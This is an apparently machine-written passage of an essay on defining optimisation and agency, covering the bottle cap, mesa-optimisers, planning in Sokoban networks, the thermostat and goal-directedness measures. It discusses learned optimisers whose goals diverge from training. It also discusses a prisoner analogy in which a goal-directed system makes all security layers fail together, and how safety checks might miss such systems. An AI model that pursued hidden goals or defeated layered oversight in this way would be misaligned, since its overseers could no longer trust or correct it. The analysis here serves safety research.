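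The definition also leaves out a case that most people would call optimisation. A program could find the minimum of a function by differentiating it and solving the resulting equation in a single step. It would not approach a target gradually, so there would be nothing to disturb on the way. Flint called the case fascinating.

A later review of Flint's essay argues that the definition's clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin will by definition head for the target from there. What remains is the standard notion of an attractor in dynamical systems theory. The reviewer thinks an agent must also *learn*, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Without that requirement, a theory of the risks from optimisation would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI. This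 is an objection to using Flint's concept in arguments about AI that need the narrower concept of an agent, not to the concept itself, since Flint says that agents are a narrower class.

### Search on the inside

Flint's definition describes behaviour, so one could apply it without looking inside the system. Filan had wanted a definition that depends on a system's internals, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) offered one a year before Flint's essay. Under that definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap runs no such search, so it isn't an optimiser, even though people have optimised it to hold water in.

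The paper's main concern is an optimiser that nobody intended. Training a neural network is a search for parameters that do well on a training objective, and it might find a network that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective only has to agree with the training objective during training. Suppose a program learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might competently navigate to the red objects. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for leaving descendants and produced human beings, who search for ways to get what they want and sometimes decide not to have children. Plants don't count as optimisers, because they only follow heuristics that evolution selected.

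The clause about search excludes bottle caps, but it also has a role in the argument. The paper is concerned with systems that push coherently in a direction their designers didn't choose, and an internal search with its own objective would explain why a system did so. The definition therefore has some claim to be a proof-generated concept, one shaped by what an argument needs. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that it assumes search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient, which leaves open whether the argument needs the search condition at all.

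Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that humans are supposed to be the model case of a mesa-optimiser but clearly don't meet the definition, because most of the optimising we do is implicit. In his view, a person making a decision usually compares three or four options at most, and the heuristics that brought those options to mind do most of the optimising. He also didn't expect anyone to find an explicit objective function in the brain. His other example is a small neural network in a simple world of chests and keys. The network moves towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise moves along the wall, yet it looks as if it were searching for ways to collect keys.

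The network is the harder case, because nobody disputes how it works internally. It shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without searching. Demski had drawn a similar boundary in *Selection vs Control* (2019), where a guided missile that steers by fixed formulae has no "goal" in the mesa-optimiser's sense, though it is still dangerous to people in its path.

The replies to Barnett defend three different things. One defends the definition by relaxing it, using the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape, Carol would leave only if she found a door open, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the other hour working on escape. A prison architect should still class Bob with Alice. Five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999 per cent certainty, because the layers fail independently when nobody is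 trying to defeat them, but Bob will arrange for all five to fail at once. The test is therefore whether explicit search explains some appreciable part of a system's behaviour, as it surely does for human beings. This is a real refinement, because the reason for counting Bob comes from how security fails and not from our intuitions about the word "optimiser". The relaxed definition includes human beings but still excludes the key-collecting network, which does no explicit search.

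A co-author of the original paper was willing to give up the definition but not the claim it was meant to support, that a trained system's goals can differ from the standard by which training selected it. This claim holds however one describes goals. Barnett himself suggested calling something an optimiser if we can usefully interpret it as pursuing goals, whether or not it searches, which is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. The co-author thought this left something out, because we can also study how goals work in the brain.

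Barnett and one of the commenters shared a third position, that the choice of definition has practical consequences. If dangerous systems contain an explicit objective, researchers can try to find it in the network and check it. If they are more like Bob or the key collector, they may have no explicit objective, and a safety method that depends on finding one would pass them as harmless.

The definition is still in use despite these objections. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains mesa-optimisers as models that search for good answers by planning, and gives humanity as the famous example.

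### What researchers have found inside networks

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, learned search was mostly hypothetical. Researchers have since found something very like it in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes on to targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and thinking ahead helps.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of how the game works. Researchers had usually taken planning to require such an explicit model, which would have ruled the network out in advance, so Bush and colleagues widened the concept. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them, whatever the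 method. This is concept-stretching, but they made each part of the new definition a test the network could fail.

Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, which way it would later step on to that square or push a box off it. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The predicted directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle, and became more accurate when the experimenters made the network wait five steps before moving. Finally, the experimenters altered the activity to make the network take a longer route than it otherwise would. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts for the player's own route, depending on the layer they altered, against roughly 30 per cent for random alterations of similar size.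 It worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts for the route of a box. The evidence for the second part of their definition, that the network evaluates its plans, is the weakest because it rests mainly on examples of routes being revised.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the inside of a network of the same design and found that it stores its plan in identifiable places. Of the 96 channels in its memory, 59 hold the future paths of the boxes and the player. Wiping the contents of these 59 lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The learned weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace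 it. The researchers understood this well enough to predict the effect of strengthening the connections that extend paths. The network had trained only on boards ten squares wide, but it solved one forty squares wide when they scaled up those connections by a factor of 1.4.

The network comfortably fits the first half of the 2019 definition of search, since it generates possible plans and discards bad ones. It is debatable whether it also has an explicitly represented objective, as the second half requires. Where two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other, but calling activation strength a score means stretching "explicitly represented" a good way.

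Evidence of this kind also calls for caution. Researchers often test whether they have found the part of a network responsible for some behaviour by replacing the signals from everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Replacing the signals changes the conditions in which the remaining part operates, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the test can rank one part above another of the same size that reproduces the behaviour better. The Sokoban findings don't rest on such methods for isolating circuits. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to limit this sort of distortion by wiping only what a channel had stored from earlier steps and letting it recompute the rest from the current board. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how networks work internally, warn more generally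 that partly understanding a mechanism can produce false confidence, and they leave it open whether present methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

The Sokoban work gives the search clause some support that doesn't depend on intuitions about bottle caps. Training can produce search without being designed to, and researchers can locate it. Knowing about it let them predict how the network would respond to changes it had never met in training. A clause invented only to exclude the cap would not have allowed such predictions. But the work supports only part of the definition. The researchers chose Sokoban and this type of network because they already suspected planning there, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Finding search in one network also doesn't show that systems without it are not optimisers.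 To defend that claim, one would have to show that they lack something important that searching systems have, such as the ability to pursue a goal competently in new surroundings, but Barnett's key collector already suggests that a simple rule can sometimes be enough.

Filan reviewed his own example some time after *Risks from Learned Optimization* had used it. He still thought that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, and still wanted a definition that would let people tell whether a program was an optimiser without running it. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one, and he thought his post had not started a fruitful public conversation. Dovetail's page also says that there is no accepted formal definition, and it lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to what Filan had in mind with their analysis of a Sokoban network, but they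 had to inspect its channels one by one while it played, and 21 of the 96 remained unexplained.

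## The thermostat: agent, device or part of a larger agent

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Unlike a bottle cap, which does the same thing whatever happens to the water, it responds to the temperature it regulates, but it does so by a rule that anyone can state in a sentence. Definitions of agency based on what a system achieves therefore tend to include the thermostat, while definitions based on what happens inside a system can exclude it only by specifying what it lacks.

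### Dennett's thermostat and his lectern

Much of the dispute goes back to *True Believers* (Dennett 1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. On this approach, we predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes that the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably and richly predictable in this way.

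Dennett himself raises the obvious counterexample, the lectern he is speaking from. It could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power. This isn't monster-barring, because predictive power was already the reason for adopting the stance.

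The answer may exclude the thermostat too, since an engineer can predict its behavior from its wiring. It might even exclude us, if Martians could predict our movements from physics alone. Dennett replies that such Martians would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through many different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what they have in common.

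Dennett grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it the ability to see occupants shivering, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the mechanism could do and makes its internal states more definitely about the temperature of this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins, so he openly engages in concept-stretching and leaves the thermostat at the bottom of the scale.

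Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that Dennett could keep the scale and leave the thermostat off it. Chemical explanations of behaviour go deeper than explanations in terms of wants, so we need a reason to mention wants. Bennett's reason is that explanations in terms of wants group together episodes that chemistry would not. An animal gets food by many different movements in response to many different sights and smells, and these episodes have nothing in common except that each movement is likely to bring it food. He calls this requirement the unity condition. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects one particular chemical fails the condition because one stimulus and one response cover everything it does, and the thermostat fails for the same reason. The condition also helps to decide whether a monkey giving an alarm call wants its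 companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby or only wants them to climb a tree.

### Scoring the two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives the system's output for each input. An agent hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action for reaching it. Each hypothesis gets a weight, which in the general version of the theory is 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. We multiply the weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed behaviour and add up the results, getting a total A for all agent hypotheses and D for all device hypotheses. If we start out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

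P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D).

Suppose that the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" each take 20 bits to write down, and that both predict every switch of a particular thermostat. Ignoring all other hypotheses, A and D are both 2^−20, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. Watching it for longer doesn't change this, because both descriptions keep making the same predictions. If the goal were two bits shorter, the probability would be 80 per cent, and if it were two bits longer, 20 per cent. Changing the programming language could easily make that much difference, which is why Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge".

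They contrast the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network picks a move from the position on the board without searching ahead, so it is as purely reactive as a thermostat. But its mechanical description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Suppose that the list takes 100 million bits and that the goal and the rules of the game take 1,000. The goal doesn't determine each move exactly, so suppose it leaves eight equally likely candidates, which adds 3 bits per move. After a game in which the network makes 100 moves, the agent description takes 1,300 bits, far fewer than the mechanical description.

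The list of numbers predicts every move exactly, so after about 33 million moves it would become a better account than "it wants to win". Orseau and colleagues note that the initial weights given to competing descriptions matter less as evidence accumulates. The network is therefore an agent for someone who has watched a few thousand games, but perhaps not for someone who has watched far more. Filan had objected on similar grounds that Yudkowsky's clause about better descriptions makes a system's status depend on how well somebody understands it.

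The penalty for complexity causes a further difficulty. If it ignores computing time, one of the possible devices is a program that works out the best action for any given goal, so a device description never needs to be much longer than the agent description. Penalising computing time prevents this, but agent hypotheses are still not penalised for their planning, and Orseau and colleagues noticed that almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of a goal's description twice. If we do this for the thermostat above, and ignore the small penalty for its computing time, its probability of being an agent falls from one half to about one in a million. The theory gives no reason to double the length rather than increase it by half. The adjustment is chosen to fit intuitions, and the classification of cases like the thermostat depends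 on it.

The experiments are easier to defend. The experimenters moved a triangle around a small grid containing four coloured balloons and scored each path under both kinds of description. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives the path, so lower is better, and a score lower by 6.85 means odds of about 940 to one.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
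|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 92.14, or 30.30 if goals may change |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, as Filan would want. The wall-follower counts as a device. The only goals in the comparison were the four balloons, so the experiment didn't test whether the wall-follower could be described as an agent with the goal of avoiding walls.

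The last path shows a successful amendment to the definition. If agents must have fixed goals, a system that changes its mind looks like a device. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed agents to switch goals, citing earlier research which found that people often do so. Each switch lowers the probability that the agent description gives to the path, so the amendment admits agents that occasionally change their minds but doesn't help a system that seems to want something new at every step.

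*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections to this approach. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, its description is already so short that no goal could shorten it. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that reduces the flow of water. The rock is not a very good example, because "it stays put" is at least as short as any goal, as with Dennett's lectern. But the general point stands, because behaviour can suit a goal by accident. One could reply by requiring the description to predict behaviour in new situations too, as the essay *grokking the intentional stance* suggests for Dennett's account. Kenton and colleagues based their own definition on a particular kind of new situation.

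### Changing what the thermostat's actions do

"Discovering Agents" counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it knew its customers cared less about price, but a rock in a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse that chooses between two squares, left and right. Because of ice, it ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and in the other one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. The three variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, the rule that relates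 it to its causes. The mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.

The test begins by changing one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, to see which of the rest respond. The mouse's policy changes if the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this. It also changes if the ice starts to send the mouse the wrong way more than half the time.

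The experimenters then cut some of the causal links. If getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects for the mouse's response to depend on, so the test labels the cheese as a goal. Finally, they cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse still responded to the cheese when its choice made no difference, it would not be responding for the sake of the consequences. It stops responding, so the test labels its choice as a decision.

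Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system, and no false ones, under five assumptions. One is that agents respond to each change in the best possible way. The theorem therefore shows how to tell ideal agents from other things, but it can't settle whether everything that adapts deserves to be called an agent. Another assumption rules out two agents with the same goal, because the procedure would otherwise merge a robot and the person it serves into one agent. Kenton and colleagues use the method Lakatos's Teacher recommended, lemma-incorporation, when they describe this failure and trace it to the assumption.

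To apply the test to a thermostat, we replace the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it is not an agent. Opening a window would not have shown this, because the thermostat would respond to the cold by heating for longer, and its rule would still be right. Withstanding disturbances is therefore not enough for agency here, though it was enough for Flint's optimising systems. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the trained policy is generally not an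 agent, because it is frozen and would not adapt.

This looks rather like monster-adjustment. Rho made the urchin satisfy Euler's formula by counting its faces differently, and Kenton and colleagues make the thermostat an agent by counting its designers as part of it. But they have a reason for considering how a system came about that is independent of the thermostat. According to an earlier analysis, a recommendation system has no incentive to change its users' opinions if it maximises *predicted* clicks instead of actual ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If they come from data on past users, then a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the policy. A diagram of the finished system alone does not show this, so considering how the system was created exposed a possible error in a safety argument.

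So they discovered something about where adaptation happens, but little about the thermostat itself. A bottle cap together with its designers also passes the test, since they would have made a different cap for a different bottle. So does the rock, if a plumber chose it for its size. Bennett had already argued against making goals depend on origins. People attributed wants to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution, and he thought goals depend on how an animal does and would behave in various environments. The mouse passes the test on those grounds, without reference to its history.

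### Frozen policies and language models

It is harder to accept that frozen policies aren't agents. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied forms plans on boards it has never seen, but nobody would expect it to cope if its pushes started pulling boxes instead. Under this definition, it plans without being an agent. Treating the training process as the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the training process and the trained network may have different goals. In the maze example that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, the training process has the goal of reaching doors, but the program it produces has the goal of reaching red objects. If only the training process is an agent, then no agent has the goal that would worry the program's designers.

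A typical language model is also frozen after training, in that its numerical weights stay the same while people use it, but it can adapt within a conversation. If a user explains that a command that used to delete files now restores them, a capable model will use the command differently from then on. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when suitably informed, and remark that we can easily inform them by talking to them. We can now inform language models in the same way, and they too usually adapt.

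Whether the model passes depends on what we call its policy. In the mouse example, the experimenters put the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and it learns only from earlier rounds. A change to a mechanism lasts for all the rounds, so the mouse can adapt to it. If each reply in a conversation is a round, the model adapts from one round to the next and can pass. If the whole conversation is a single round and the model remembers nothing afterwards, it fails because it follows the same fixed rule every time, with everything said so far as the input. We could also describe a person as a fixed rule, with a lifetime's experience as the input, so this description is not enough to show that the model is not an agent.

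It is more useful to run the test on each conversation separately and report which changes the model adapts to. The step where the experimenters cut causal links would be especially informative. A model that changes its behaviour because the command now has a different effect should stop doing so when told that the command has no effect. If it goes on as before, it may only be reacting to the wording. By the same standard, a thermostat that checked whether the room was getting warmer, and reversed its rule if not, would pass the test for one kind of change. This seems right, since it would have some flexibility that an ordinary thermostat lacks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes.

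### Requirements the thermostat cannot meet

Several recent papers exclude the thermostat by adding a requirement to the definition of agency. This is monster-barring if the requirement's only purpose is to exclude the thermostat, so we should ask whether there would be a reason to include it even if no one had raised the thermostat as a counterexample.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, would clearly exclude the thermostat, because they require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Building a model means copying information from the environment, and comparing actions means copying the model once for each action, but the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state. They conclude that a system operating entirely by quantum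 rules, without the stable states of ordinary objects, could not be an agent. Even if it were given unlimited copies, such a system could not reliably compare the results and carry out the best action.

The argument Adlam and colleagues make depends on deliberation, so their requirement that agents deliberate is proof-generated. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because it has no model to copy and compares no alternatives. They allow that other fields may call a thermostat an agent for their own purposes. They also cite theorems showing that a system must have learned a model of its world if it can pursue long-term goals in complex environments or adapt to enough different ones. These theorems support the connection between models and versatile agents, but they don't show that a system with one simple job is not an agent.

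In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) seek a measurable condition that applies equally to computer chips and to neurons grown in a dish. They want one because people who mistake behaviour for agency may assign moral responsibility wrongly. They divide systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but process information in a fixed way, and Class III systems change how they process information in response to their own past outputs. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. But the thermostat is also part of the motivation. Their case against judging agency by behaviour rests partly on the premise that most people would not want to call a thermostat an agent, since it has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives.

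Their treatment of the thermostat is also inconsistent. In a Class I system, one should be able to work out the input from the output, but one can't work out how cold a room is from the fact that the heating is on. They put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. The thermostat in their simulation switches at fixed intervals regardless of its input, which makes it more like a timer. These problems don't affect the verdict, because both classes fall short of Class III. But a single electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity reaches Class III, so the condition separates adaptive systems from fixed ones without testing whether they evaluate alternatives.

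Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to judge how much a situation matters. This requirement addresses a practical problem for personal assistants. An assistant that notices an urgent warning from work, a string of family messages and a health alert has to decide which of them, if any, justifies an interruption. Ferreira sets two conditions: the system must interpret its input using something it has kept from before, and it must weigh significance by degrees instead of testing a fixed rule. An ordinary thermostat fails both. It tests a fixed rule, and although it keeps its temperature setting, Ferreira says that merely comparing the input with a stored threshold doesn't satisfy the first condition.

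That clause looks more like monster-barring than the rest, and it may not exclude every thermostat. Kagan and colleagues mention that many modern thermostats respond to the size of the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Such a thermostat responds by degrees and uses a record of the past, so it arguably satisfies both parts. Ferreira could reply that past errors have nothing to do with significance, but would then have to explain what significance is without mentioning thermostats. The requirement also excludes a chatbot without lasting memory, because Ferreira treats the conversation so far as part of the input. Such a chatbot would fail the requirement even if it passed Kenton and colleagues' test within a conversation.

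*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) draws its minimum requirements for an agent from recurring themes in the literature. It excludes purely reactive systems, including language models that respond only to the immediate context. It also requires that an agent's goals adapt to the environment instead of being fixed targets. Both requirements exclude the thermostat, but the second also seems to exclude a chess program, however far ahead it plans, because its target is always to win.

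*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) deals with the same problem in a theory of consciousness. The theory's candidates for a subject are systems whose own past shapes their future responses. A conventional thermostat doesn't qualify, because we can replace it with an equivalent one without interrupting any such history. The paper also considers bacteria and simple engineered controllers that might meet the theory's conditions. It does not rule them out for being simple, and accepts that any that do meet the conditions would have a minimal form of experience.

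## Making agency relative to an observer, or giving up one definition

Whether the thermostat counted as an agent depended on choices that have little to do with thermostats. Counting the length of a goal's description twice moved the thermostat from borderline case to device, and counting its designers as part of the system made it an agent. Researchers can keep looking for the right choices, but some have concluded that a classification holds only relative to those choices, and others have given up on a single definition.

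### The choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They start from an account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent must have four properties. Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system has each property requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle, and these four choices make up the reference frame.

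| Property | What it means | What one must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | The system originates what it does | Which causal variables to consider |
| Normativity | The system has goals or norms | What makes a goal meaningful |
| Adaptivity | The system steers by its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

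Niels Bohr gave an example of how agency could be relative to an observer. A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we could count a program's whole neural network as the agent, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones as part of the world it observes. Even which policy is best for the agent depends on where we draw this boundary.

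To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's energy came from the ball, so we hesitate to say that the wall did anything. In a causal model, however, whether an action originates in a system depends on which variables the modeller included, as Kenton and colleagues had said of their own test. Adaptivity similarly depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule relating inputs to outputs must change.

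The rock and the broken thermostat bear on normativity. We can describe a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as wanting to set the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill, or even to convince everyone that it is a rock. Since any behaviour fits some goal, we need a principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. Dennett's principle was usefulness for prediction, and other researchers prefer simple goals. Abel and colleagues regard any such principle as part of the frame. On their view, the stuck thermostat may have a meaningful goal in one frame and none in another, and there is no frame-independent fact about whether it has one.

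The argument shows that we need these choices, but not that they are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call them. For boundaries and causal variables, they claim only that at least two *plausible* frames give different results, and no frame could be implausible if every choice were equally good. They don't yet define a frame formally or explain how to choose one. Physicists also measure speed relative to a frame, but they can convert a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames. Without similar rules for agency, we know that verdicts can differ between frames but not when they will.

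The conclusion may also apply to everything, not only to agency. *Grokking the intentional stance* maintains that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and adds in a footnote that Dennett would probably say much the same about trees. A commenter went further and said that there is no such fact about whether anything is anything. But people seldom disagree about which things are trees. If agents and trees are relative in the same way, this relativity can't explain why agency is so prone to counterexamples. We would still have to explain why the frames people use agree about trees and disagree about thermostats.

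### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) had already quantified a relative notion of agency in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a clumsy agent and a skilled one will act differently. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. Such a policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. If Q is the set of these policies and π is the policy the system actually follows, then

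MEG(π) = max over q in Q of E_π [ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ].

Here d is a decision, s is what the system observed before making it, and n is the number of options it had. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. We find the policy in Q that best predicts the system and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. With only one decision, the policies in Q give each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β is competence. If β is log 2, the two options have weights of 2 and ½, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which match the mouse's behaviour exactly. On average this prediction scores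 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, in natural logarithms, while random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. The difference of 0.19 is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese.

A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether good or bad.

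Suppose instead that a mouse always goes right. It finds the cheese half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese, at any level of competence, predicts its moves no better than chance, and its score for cheese is 0. It scores the full 0.69 with respect to its own position, because "it wants to be on the right" fits its behaviour perfectly. The stuck thermostat is like this mouse. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any policy without randomness gets the top score with respect to its own actions, and they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The rock scores lower than the mouse unless we pretend that it has alternatives, because with only one option the highest possible score is log 1 = 0.

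The target is thus part of the frame, as Abel and colleagues would expect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that some choices make no difference. Doubling every utility or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged, whereas under the earlier method they adapted, doubling the utilities would make the mouse look more goal-directed. They also prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, its score for the nearer thing is at least as high as its score for the more distant one. An agent that is goal-directed with respect to next week must therefore be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. These results are a small step toward a theory of how verdicts in different frames are related, which Abel and colleagues leave for later.

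MEG also doesn't require anyone to label variables as mechanisms, as Kenton and colleagues' procedure does. In the mouse example, that procedure finds an agent if certain variables are labelled as mechanisms and none if they aren't, although the causes are the same. But MEG compares a goal with pure chance, not with a mechanical rule as Orseau and colleagues did, so an ordinary thermostat that always switches correctly gets the highest score.

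### Objections to the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. They first imagine the mouse in a grid without any cheese. All ways of moving about are then equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering. MEG is 0 in this case, as MacDermott and colleagues prove for any goal that a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. However, reaching a maximum of 0 is not evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. A better objection is that a mouse may badly want cheese and have no way of showing it. MacDermott and colleagues agree, and say that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily the lack of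 a goal.

Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the proof may not apply here, since we could say that the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true here too, so the score is 0 on either description.

Their objection about granularity is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. We can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition that happened to hold, and the same behaviour will fit both versions.

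For example, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best policies for a small grid in which the goal was to reach any square in a region of one to four squares. The score measured against the true goal fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. When they used a program to find a goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares explained it better than the true goal did.

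An experimenter can't distinguish these two goals by watching the system on one grid, but could block the nearest squares and see whether it heads for the others. Experiments could also answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse, such as whether it would run after a new piece of cheese. No finite set of trials will rule out every further qualification. For most purposes only a few qualifications matter, but which ones depends on the purpose, and to that extent Rajcic and Søgaard are right.

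Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid. Each observes the other's decision, and both decide at once, so the diagram of causes contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. Real mice can only react to what the other has already done, so a diagram with a separate variable for each moment has no loop. A harder problem is that a mouse may have to guess whether its rival is bluffing, and the time needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of options. This makes goal-directedness hard to compute, but it doesn't make it subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a lack of measurement is not evidence that goal-directedness is absent.

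They think looking inside the system does not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode their goals directly, but sorting points into two groups is a poor example of pursuing a goal. The researchers who studied Sokoban networks had more success by examining the networks' activity during play.

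Rajcic and Søgaard would still keep such measures as tools for suitable settings, with the assumptions stated. But they would rather watch systems interact in realistic simulations than try to detect their goals. They acknowledge that the simulations would have to anticipate how people will use these systems.

### Alpha's two urchins

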